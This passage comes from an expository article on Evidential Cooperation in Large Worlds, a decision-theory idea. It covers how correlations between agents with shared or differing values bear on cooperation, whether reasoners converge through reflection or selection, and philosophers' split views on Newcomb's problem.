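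Halving both correlations doesn't change which choice is better, but halving only the correlation with agents who have other values does. With these payoffs, defecting is better if your correlation with agents who share your values is more than about three times as strong as your correlation with the rest. Chi and Aldred conclude that, in a large enough population, the better choice depends on the ratio of the two correlations, not their absolute size.

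DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, ECL may give agents little reason to change what they do. He thinks this holds at least for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

Treutlein's model raises the same issue. When there are very many agents, it isn't a problem by itself if most of them reason differently from you, but it becomes one if agents with other goals are especially likely to do so, because they are the ones whose help you hope to gain. A low f may therefore be enough in a large universe, but only if f is above zero and the agents who reason like you include some with different goals.

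### Convergence through reflection

Agents might come to reason alike for reasons other than coherence pressure, such as shared training. Chi and Aldred suggest that good reasoners should move toward the one objectively rational way to reason, if there is one, and that otherwise successful agents may still converge on whatever ways of reasoning work best. They acknowledge that this argument is contested.

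Agents seem most likely to converge on what works best where they get feedback. Oesterheld imagines a planet where near copies of agents appear regularly, play games like Hofstadter's with each other, and reproduce in proportion to their winnings. Agents that cooperate with their near copies and defect against everyone else would spread. Nothing similar rewards cooperation with distant civilizations, because their help never arrives in a form that could influence evolution or a training process. A disposition to cooperate with them would have to develop as a by-product of something else.

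Agents could also adopt the same algorithms because those are the best available. But two agents that install the same program for sorting or route planning may still disagree about whether their own choices are evidence about strangers. For their decisions to be correlated, they would have to share the part of their reasoning that settles that question. High stakes might make this more likely, as they did for the two agents betting on a digit of π.

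Philosophers' views on Newcomb's problem offer a rough test of whether people who reflect on the same arguments come to agree. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes and about 20% favored taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor taking both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing, so he and many specialists have reached opposite conclusions about the same problem. Far more capable reasoners might find an argument that settles the matter.

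Even then, agreement might not lead to cooperation. If every agent concluded that causal decision theory was correct, they would all reason alike but give no weight to the evidence their own choices provide about what the others choose. They would also have no reason to rewrite themselves, because no rewrite could affect agents in another part of the universe.
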